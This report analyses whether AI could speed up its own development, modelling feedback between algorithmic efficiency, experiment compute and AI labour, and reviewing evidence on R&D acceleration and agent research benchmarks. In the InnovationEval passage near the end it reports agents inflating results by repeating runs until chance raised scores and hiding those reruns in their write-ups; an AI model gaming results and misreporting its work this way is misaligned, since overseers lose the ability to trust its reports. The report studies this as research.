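Forethought describes how better algorithms could make experiments cheaper, which could in turn lead to better algorithms. If better algorithms made it possible to train a GPT-3-sized system on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. The formula shows how strong this effect could be, though the derivation below is this report's own.

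Suppose that a useful test is one that reaches a fixed level of capability, such as GPT-4's. If K is the lab's physical compute for experiments, the number of tests is E = A × K, because doubling efficiency halves the compute that each test takes. The growth of E is then the growth of A plus the growth of K. Putting this into the steady-growth formula and solving for the growth of A gives:

growth of A = r × [γ × growth of K + (1 − γ) × growth of L] / (1 − γr)

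Without the feedback, A would grow at the rate given by the numerator. The feedback multiplies this steady growth rate by 1 / (1 − γr), which is 1.8 at γ = 0.45 and r = 1. The multiplier is the sum 1 + 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.09 and so on, because each round of improvements lets researchers run more tests, which lead to a further, smaller round. If growth in chips and staff alone would double efficiency every 18 months, the feedback would shorten that to about 10 months.

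| Weight of experiments (γ) | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.45 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.3 | Unbounded | Unbounded |

Once γr reaches 1, growth has no steady rate and keeps speeding up as long as the lab adds chips or staff. With γ at 0.45, that takes an r of at least 2.2. Below that, the loop still makes progress faster, but the annual percentage gain would shrink if the lab stopped adding both chips and staff.

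The loop disappears if tests must use a fixed share of the largest run's operations, because E then doesn't rise with A. In an intermediate case, where the number of useful tests rises with the square root of A, the multiplier is 1.3 at γ = 0.45 and r = 1.

It is easy to count this loop twice. If researchers estimate r from past data and use physical compute as the measure of experiments, the extra tests that better algorithms made possible are already part of their result. The underlying r is then:

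r = fitted r / (1 + γ × fitted r)

A fitted value of 1 corresponds to an underlying r of 0.69 when γ = 0.45. The loop accounts for the difference, so multiplying the historical growth rate by another 1.8 would count the loop twice.

The formula also assumes that extra tests lead to new improvements at once, but improvements can't build on each other faster than labs can train and check models. Forethought argues that labs could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. For example, a 30-fold gain could make a run three times shorter and still leave a tenfold gain for a more capable model. The delay is already small for pretraining at GPT-4's scale, which now takes days, but it is much larger for changes that a lab can judge only after weeks of reinforcement learning.

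### AI labour as a second loop

Better algorithms also let a lab run more AI systems as researchers on the same chips. If AI systems did all the research and their number rose in proportion to efficiency, A, then L would grow with A, as E does in the first loop. The condition for progress to accelerate on fixed chips then depends on which inputs grow with A.

| What grows with A | Condition for acceleration | r needed at γ = 0.45 |
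|---|---|---|
| Experiments only | γr above 1 | 2.2 |
| Labour only | (1 − γ)r above 1 | 1.8 |
| Both | r above 1 | 1 |

Whitfill and Wu give conditions under which AI labour would produce explosive growth with a fixed number of experiments. If labour readily replaces experiments, r must exceed 1. In the Cobb-Douglas case, (1 − γ)r must exceed 1, and if labour and experiments are complements, φ must exceed 1. The last condition is very demanding, because past discoveries would have to make new ones so much easier that progress sped up even with a fixed research effort.

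Progress could still be fast below the threshold. Forethought works through a case with an r of 0.7 for AI labour, in which the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even with this slowdown, software becomes about 30 times more efficient in less than a year.

### How large is r?

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in research input. Their estimates differ largely because they count different things as input.

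Forethought started with computer vision, where efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. Its figures for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After allowing for post-training and for new abilities not counted in efficiency figures, it put r, this ratio, at 1 to 4 for AI software. It then cut this to 0.5 to 2, because the historical gains came while researchers had more hardware every year.

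A later paper, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), makes the adjustments one at a time:

- It doubles the 1.4 to 2.8, because more efficient training also makes models more capable.
- It raises this to 4 for post-training.
- It lowers it to 3, because compute for experiments would no longer grow.
- It lowers it to 1.7, because researchers could no longer pick the easy ideas that each new scale of hardware opens up.
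- It lowers it to 1.2, because returns will probably worsen by 2030.

The final range is 0.4 to 3.6. The upward steps multiply the starting value by almost 3, and the downward steps divide it by more than 3. Many of these steps are guesses, and they could easily have ended at 0.8.

Tadepalli estimates r from the efficiency of running models rather than training them, because that determines how many AI researchers a lab can run on its chips. This efficiency improved by about 0.92 a year in log terms while lab staff grew by 0.86, which gives an r of 1.07. Tadepalli also compares this result with other estimates, including two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for language models and computer vision.

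| Source | What became more efficient | Research input | r (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, March 2025 | Computer vision | Researchers | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Forethought, March 2025 | AI software on fixed hardware | Researchers, with adjustments | 0.5–2 |
| Forethought, August 2025 | AI software on fixed hardware | Researchers, with adjustments | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Published papers | 1.9 (1.1–3.2) |
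| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.95 |
| Tadepalli | Running language models | Lab staff | 1.07 (0.45–2.5) |

The 0.95 figure is the return to labour and compute combined. If AI labour grows while the stock of chips stays fixed, only the return to labour matters. Ho and Whitfill give compute about two thirds of the weight, which leaves labour with about a third of 0.95, or 0.32. The same adjustment would reduce the 1.9 figure to about 0.63. On this view, growth in AI labour alone falls well short of what is required for acceleration.

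For the estimate based on papers, though, dividing by three is right only if experiments grew as fast as research effort. If labs ran no more useful experiments than before, growth in labour accounts for all the progress, and the estimate shouldn't be divided at all. The result depends on how large an experiment has to be to count as useful. In Ho and Whitfill's data for OpenAI, compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold, while efficiency is assumed to have tripled. With γ at 0.45, the steady-growth formula gives three different results from the same history.

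| Size of a useful test | Growth in tests per year | Implied r | Strength of feedback with AI labour on fixed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of operations | 3.7-fold | 1.05 | 0.57 |
| Fixed capability | 11-fold | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Fixed share of the largest run | None | 2.35 | 1.29 |

Progress accelerates if the number in the last column is above 1. In the bottom row, better algorithms don't reduce the compute that tests need, so the experiment-only loop is absent, but the feedback is strongest. Forethought's August paper makes a similar argument. It treats runs close to the size of the best current models as the most important experiments, and points out that growth in compute has not increased the number of these runs. This is why it lowers r only from 4 to 3 to account for experiment compute no longer growing.

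The 1.29 estimate is probably too high. It attributes to labour every gain that didn't come from extra tests, including any that came from using old ideas in bigger training runs. It also assumes that researchers can make up for any shortage of tests. If they can't, a lab that can run only a fixed number of tests will soon gain little from more AI labour.

### Correcting for growing training runs

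Scale-dependent improvements make estimates of r too high for a lab with fixed chips. Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a change whose multiplier grows from 1.1 in small runs to 4 in large ones. All the figures in the essay are made up for illustration. If a lab discovers the change early and measures its benefit after its training runs have grown for years, the estimate of algorithmic progress includes the factor of 4. A lab whose runs had to stay at the original size would get only 1.1.

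The size of the error depends on how often a lab measures. Suppose a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It calculates from the scaling curve of its 2025 methods that those methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model. The measured gain is 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.

Davidson's correction is to try the 2026 methods at the 2025 training size. If they use 10²⁵ FLOP to produce a model that would have taken the old methods 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months, so that their training runs grow only a little between measurements, and concludes that the correction is small.

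It may still matter, because r is close to the threshold. Lowering the measured gain from 3.3 (before rounding) to 2.5 reduces logarithmic growth by 24%, which would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9. Estimates that cover many years need a larger correction, because training runs grew so much over that time. Forethought's August paper already made such a correction when it lowered r from 3 to 1.7, so applying Davidson's correction to its final 1.2 would correct for the same problem twice.

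Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only until they outgrow the available training compute. Further discoveries would then not raise capability until the lab bought more chips. But they suggest that labs may have found so many scale-dependent methods because they expected their training runs to keep growing. A lab with fixed compute would look for methods that work well at that size, as academic groups already do. Past data can't show how many such methods are left to find.

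### Bottlenecks and growth spurts

The feedback loop may also accelerate progress at first, then weaken as a shortage of one input limits what the others can contribute. Cunningham and colleagues list five inputs that could run short: human labour, compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers, training compute and data.

They expect growth spurts in particular, because AI will help with some parts of model training more than others. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each take half the compute. If AI makes one step ten times as efficient, the whole process becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Further improvements to that step alone can never make the whole process twice as efficient. Gains are also limited when a method is near its natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's peak speed can become at most twice as fast.

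Cheap experiments could cause this kind of spurt. A lab can now run many more pretraining tests in a month, and the parts of a recipe it can judge from pretraining loss may improve quickly. The remaining compute would then go increasingly to slower stages, such as reinforcement learning on long tasks.

Cunningham and colleagues also make a rough estimate of whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. They set r at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They combine this with the historical link between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges models' results on many tests into one scale. On these assumptions, each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by 15% for progress to accelerate. They estimate that the actual figure since early 2025 is about 9%, using a fourfold speedup reported by Anthropic's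 staff that they consider too high.

The 15% threshold is inversely proportional to r. If r were 1.7, the threshold would be about 9%, and the same evidence would put progress right at the threshold. The calculation is therefore only as accurate as the estimate of r. It also averages over a period in which AI's contribution to research was rising, so the latest models may add more per point than the average.

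### What happens if compute growth slows?

If experiments drive progress and labour doesn't, slower growth in compute hurts twice: training runs grow more slowly, and so does the number of tests. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this case. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes with a given reliability. In their model, algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute, which is the formula above with γ = 1. That leads to:

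growth of time horizon = constant × (1 + r) × growth of compute

The 1 stands for larger training runs and the r for better algorithms. With r at 0.95, the two matter almost equally. If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the time horizon. When the model also includes human researchers, whose number keeps growing, the fall is about 45%. (That calculation gives labour a weight of 0.67, although Ho and Whitfill estimated that weight for compute. Swapping the two brings the fall closer to half.)

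The experiment-only loop would not lessen the effect of a slowdown in the growth that chips and staff provide. It multiplies that growth, so halving the growth also halves the result.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting forecast, AI systems reach a time horizon of one month at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, they reach the same horizon seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

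As a check, they looked at the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share the same methods. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, as they assume in their forecast. This supports the link between training compute and ability, but it doesn't test whether experiments drive algorithmic progress. The forecast's dates are also outdated, because it assumes that time horizon doubles every seven months. METR's later figures, which Tadepalli uses, show it doubling every 131 days since 2023.

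The proportional rule still gives a rough idea of the risk. New AI computing capacity worldwide has recently grown 2.5-fold a year. If a lab's compute growth slows to that rate from fourfold a year, its logarithmic growth rate falls by a third. Under the model, a doubling time of 131 days would lengthen to about 200.

Forethought's August paper reaches a very different forecast by assuming that AI has fully automated research. It holds compute fixed and lets AI labour grow with efficiency. Under these assumptions, it gives a probability of about 60% that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into one year, and about 20% that they would compress more than ten. Much of that comes from a one-time jump when automation arrives, which Forethought guesses would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast. Whitfill and colleagues' main model rules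 out this outcome because it leaves out labour. The two forecasts differ mainly in how much they assume abundant labour can achieve with a fixed number of experiments, which neither paper measures.

### Measurements that would settle the question

The most valuable number is the rate of efficiency progress at fixed compute. Tadepalli simulated 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, and AI progress sustained its own acceleration in 49% of them. The share was 0% in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Learning that one rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. (The model leaves out shortages of experiment compute, so the true uncertainty is larger.)

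Labs could measure much of this cheaply. Davidson's correction takes one extra training run, with this year's methods at last year's size. That costs $23 million to $45 million for a run of GPT-4's size. Cunningham and colleagues ask for efficiency estimates at several sizes, which would also show how much of the progress depends on scale. They also want labs to publish their split of research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. They found no data on the last of these.

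A lab could estimate the weight of experiments, γ, by randomly giving half its research teams four times as much compute as the others. Those teams should progress 1.5 times as fast if γ is 0.3, 1.9 times as fast if it is 0.45, and 2.6 times as fast if it is 0.7. But discoveries are uneven. One idea, for example, made the NanoGPT speedrun six times faster. If the spread between teams' results is as large as the average result, a comparison of ten teams with ten others has a typical error of a factor of 1.6, which is too large to tell these values of γ apart reliably. About 100 teams in each group would reduce the error to 15%. A lab could use AI agents as the teams, but the result might not hold for people.

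Even a precise estimate of γ would not establish whether better algorithms reduce the compute needed for useful tests. A lab could check this by going back through its scaling ladders and finding the smallest run that correctly showed whether each change helped. The experiment-only loop is operating if that size has fallen as algorithms improved, and absent if it has risen in step with the largest run.

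Old records are biased because labs rarely train a large model with a change that failed in small tests. To correct for this, a lab would have to retest a random sample of rejected ideas at a larger size. Twenty runs at a tenth of GPT-4's size would cost $46 million to $90 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

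## What happens when AI systems write and run the experiments?

When AI agents write the code for experiments, a lab can test many more ideas, and chips and good ideas become scarcer than programming time. The best evidence on how much this speeds up progress comes from Anthropic. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have recently been improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credits AI with most of the speed-up. That share is in dispute, because a lab whose researchers become faster also has good reason to buy more chips. In tests outside the labs, the best agents choose small experiments at least as well as human experts, but do badly at carrying out a whole research project.

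### More ideas for the same chips

An Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). With AI help, they try far more. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI model, quotes another researcher as being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code."

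Suppose a lab has 100 researchers who each take two days to code an idea, and it tests every idea in a run a thousandth the size of GPT-4's. The lab runs 50 tests a day, which cost $1.2 million to $2.3 million in total. If agents cut the coding time to a quarter of a day, the researchers have 400 ideas ready each day, and testing them all costs $9 million to $18 million. Over 250 working days, testing would cost between $2.3 billion and $4.5 billion, up from a few hundred million dollars without the agents.

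With eight times as many ideas, a lab that keeps its old budget can test one in eight, or test all of them in runs an eighth of the size. Smaller runs are more likely to miss changes that only help at scale. Testing more ideas also lets more useless ones pass by luck. In the earlier example with 280 ideas, about six useless ones passed the first round, and with eight times as many, about 50 would. The extra ideas are probably worse on average too, since researchers presumably coded the most promising ones first.

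### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models but did not ask to try those models itself.

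METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team agreed. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
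|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from choices such as how to model the spread of difficulty among tasks, and METR found that most alternatives fit the data about equally well. An acceleration of only 1.1 is therefore hard to rule out from the index alone.

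METR suggests the 1.4 figure could be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic also had a slow stretch before late 2025, so part of the acceleration could be the company catching up. But the newest unreleased models make a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

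Faster progress doesn't show by itself that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the public index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so that speedup can't explain the new one, but another new training method could have a similar effect.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. METR calls this judgement very uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure.

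Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic did not want confidential details to help its competitors move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR was still free to state its conclusions and say where they depended on hidden evidence.

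*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Barlark reports that this included experiment compute. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. METR may mean that Anthropic has enough chips to test all the extra ideas, or only that it can buy more when it needs them. The second would be a much weaker claim about how far researchers can do without chips.

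Anthropic's public estimates of how much AI speeds up progress rose during the year. In April, it said the effect was well short of doubling the pace, and in August that it was significant but still less than a doubling. Anthropic expressed more doubt about this in a private version of the August report, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thinks it has already passed.

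### Faster researchers or more chips?

METR ruled out growth in the compute for training runs as an explanation for the acceleration, but not growth in the compute for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that when a lab's researchers speed up, the lab has a strong incentive to buy proportionally more experiment compute. After allowing for this, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

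The calculation uses Greenblatt's formula, in which the speed of progress is labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. Suppose that AI makes researchers K times as productive. Each chip becomes more valuable, because it now has better ideas to test, so the lab buys more until the last chip is worth only what it costs. With C as experiment compute, the value of a little more of it is:

value of extra compute ∝ K^0.55 × C^−0.55

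If the price of compute stays the same, the lab buys more until C has also grown K-fold. Progress is then K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, AI contributes 55% of the gain and the extra compute 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to the extra compute. The remaining 20% is due to other causes.

The weak point, which Tadepalli acknowledges, is the assumption that the price of compute stays constant. A lab that wants more chips immediately has to outbid other buyers or divert chips from serving customers and training models. The table shows what the formula gives if researchers become four times as productive and the price of extra compute rises by a fixed factor with every doubling.

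| Price rise with each doubling of compute | Growth in experiment compute | AI's part of the joint gain | AI's part of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0-fold | 55% | 44% |
| 15% | 2.8-fold | 62% | 50% |
| 50% | 2.0-fold | 72% | 57% |
| 2.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 81% | 64% |
| 4-fold | 1.3-fold | 85% | 68% |

Tadepalli emphasises that AI accounts for 80% of the joint gain only if the price of compute rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling, which is very steep. But a rise of just 15% per doubling is enough for AI to account for half of the acceleration. Anthropic paid much more for short-term compute than for compute under its long-term deals, so it could not buy extra compute at a constant price.

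Two other assumptions matter less or may have made AI's share too high. Anthropic might have been slow to move chips to experiments, but AI would account for 80% of the joint gain only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Labour might also deserve more weight than 0.55, and at 0.9 AI would account for 72% of the acceleration. However, labs spend less on staff than on research compute, which suggests a weight below a half, and a weight of a third would give AI only 27%.

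Anthropic's spending offers a partial check on how much extra compute contributed. METR compared the past year with a period in which experiment compute was already growing, so extra compute explains an acceleration only if it grew faster than before. You finds that Anthropic's total compute spending has grown about fourfold a year since 2023. It was 3.8 times its year-earlier level in the first half of 2026 and about 4.8 times in the third quarter, or 1.2 times what fourfold growth would give. If experiment compute rose by the same extra factor of 1.2, progress would be only about 9% faster under Greenblatt's formula. Unless Anthropic also moved a lot of chips to experiments from other uses, or got far more computing for its money, the extra chips look too few to explain 36% of a doubling.

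The dispute is partly about which gains to credit to AI. If Anthropic bought chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI also indirectly caused the gain from those chips. How the gain is divided between AI and chips matters most if chips run short. When AI doubles researchers' productivity, progress becomes twice as fast if the lab also doubles its experiment compute, but only 1.46 times as fast if it adds no chips. This is why Tadepalli thinks the argument favours regulations that restrict research compute.

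### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra estimates the required speedup in three steps and gets a factor of about ten.

Researchers find compute multipliers, and a model's overall capability also depends on the size of its training run. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the multipliers have to supply the whole acceleration:

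required speed-up in multipliers = 2 + (growth of training compute / normal growth of multipliers)

The growth rates are measured on a logarithmic scale. If training compute grows 4.3-fold a year, the answer is 2.6 when multipliers normally grow 10-fold and 3.3 when they normally grow only threefold. Cotra uses 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

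Labour is only one of the inputs to finding multipliers. With equal weights for labour and experiments, and no extra experiments, labour has to rise by the square of the required speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times. (Greenblatt's exponents give 3.5 to 7.4.)

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the same pace takes more and more labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten to account for this and calls it very uncertain. The correction could be much larger. If returns to research (r) are 1 and multipliers normally triple in a year, doubling that pace takes 4 times the normal labour on the first day and 12 times after six months. Tripling it takes 9 times at first and 81 times after six months. This argument makes ten a low estimate, unless AI's contribution became large only recently.

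Cotra and Tadepalli's arguments point in opposite directions. If experiment compute has risen in step with productivity, the productivity multiple does not need to be squared. Researchers who are 2 to 3 times as productive would be enough at first, and 3.5 times would be enough after six months at twice the normal pace.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, estimates the speed-up from the amount of code instead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives:

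labour speed-up = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This result hardly depends on how easily coding can replace the rest of a researcher's work. If the two are hard to substitute for each other (an elasticity of 0.5), researchers must be coding 23 times as fast and spending most of the time saved on other work, which gives a speed-up of 2.75. If they are easy to substitute (an elasticity of 2), researchers code less than 5 times as fast but spend 83% of their time coding, and the speed-up is 2.91.

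The quality of the code matters more. Anthropic warns that the factor of 8 almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, a rough figure from an early-2025 experiment, the estimate falls to about 2. Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, thinks the true increase in useful code may be closer to 2.5-fold, which would make researchers only 1.6 times as fast. But a 1.3-fold speed-up in everything except coding would raise the basic estimate from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5.

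Anthropic has since reported in its stock-market filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level (Infobae, October 2026). Under Kwa's formula, that implies a speed-up of 6.7 times. This estimate is much more sensitive to the elasticity than the earlier one, ranging from 3.7 to 9.6 as the elasticity goes from 0.5 to 1.5. The fivefold jump in one quarter is more likely to reflect agents writing a lot of low-value code than an equally fast rise in useful output.

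Anthropic's employees give higher figures. In a March 2026 survey, the median answer was that AI had multiplied their output by 4. In informal polls in October, where staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, the average was about 12. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. In its May review of Anthropic's earlier risk report, METR (2026) also found that a staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. In METR's early-2025 experiment, software developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

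| Estimate of the labour speed-up | Period | Speed-up | Pace of finding multipliers, with no extra experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff survey, median | March 2026 | 4 | 2.1 times |
| Kwa, from code output | Second quarter | 2.5 | 1.7 times |
| Kwa's formula with the newer code figure | Third quarter | 6.7 | 2.8 times |
| Cotra, from METR's assessment | October | About 10 | 3.5 times |
| Staff polls, average | October | About 12 | 3.9 times |

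The last column uses Greenblatt's exponents and does not account for ideas getting harder to find. METR's doubling of overall progress requires a pace of roughly 2 to 3 in that column. Kwa's estimate is slightly below that range, though researchers may well have become faster between spring and October. The polls match Cotra's figure, but they could also match it because respondents overrate their own speed-up.

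### Choosing experiments with fewer chips

Agents would ease the shortage of chips if they chose better experiments than people do. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* on eight research problems, including selecting pretraining data and pretraining small language models. The model under test designs each experiment and interprets the result. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on one H100. Each attempt gets 40 hours of chip time, worth $60 to $120.

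Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who worked under the same limits with the same coding agent. They compared each model with the best human attempt on each problem. If an expert took 40 chip-hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with an efficiency 2.3 times the expert standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it doubled every 14 months.

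If this advantage carried over to a frontier lab, using Opus 5.5 would be like having 2.3 times as much compute for experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make progress about 1.45 times as fast. There are several reasons to expect a smaller gain. The test problems fit on one chip and have quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few problems this could be chance. The test also gives each agent one chip and one experiment at a time, so it measures how much sooner an agent gets a result, not how many fewer chips it needs.

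Models' final scores, regardless of the compute they used, have improved much more slowly, doubling only every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Models were also worse than people at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. Skipping these repeats would be a problem for a lab looking for gains of 5% to 20%.

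*TasteVal* also provides some direct evidence on whether more thinking can replace experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, it became 1.38 times as efficient but cost 53% more. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain may not be real. If it is, a lab can partly make up for scarce chips by using more AI labour to plan each experiment. Part of the gain could come from predicting results, since an agent that knows how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. Models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction.

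None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained an invented component. Most of the efficient ones combined published methods, as the agents in the NanoGPT speedrun did. But the human experts didn't invent anything either, and 72% of their submissions were also combinations. Combining known methods may be the best strategy when the goal is to raise a clear score with 40 chip-hours.

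### Research without human direction

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the work Claude "led" was still done under human supervision.

AI can't double the pace of research just by doing 26% of the work. Even if it did that part instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go at most 1 / (1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. Most of a larger speed-up would have to come from AI helping people with the remaining 74%. This fits METR's finding, as Globaia summarises it, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting researchers. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers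 described "signs of life".

InnovationEval, from Epoch AI, tests whether an agent can discover a new training method without help. Owen and Bye (2026) describe its first trial in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* and answer "not yet". They chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They then gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, 3,000 GPU-hours each (worth $4,500 to $9,000) and no internet access. Each agent had to come up with a post-training method, write the code, run the experiments and beat a strong baseline.

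Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and the part that followed the rules achieved 15% after a correction for time. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both agents inflated their results. They repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a higher score, and Fable 5 gave the hope of a luckier result as its only reason for doing so. Its write-up barely mentioned these reruns, and Sol's left them out. A lab that didn't check such agents' work would waste computing time on the reruns and then on larger tests of methods that don't work. Checking takes human time, which reduces the benefit of automating the research.

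GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but still did not match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Agents therefore had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one. InnovationEval has so far used only one invention. Owen and Bye say that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse than recent ones.

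*TasteVal* and InnovationEval both give the agent a number to improve, but much research begins without one. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a test without such a target. Agents received the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the paper's human authors graded the results. In two trials, the agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research question. Two papers are a small sample, but agents with these strengths would fill a lab's queue with working experiments and still depend on people to decide which questions should get computing time.
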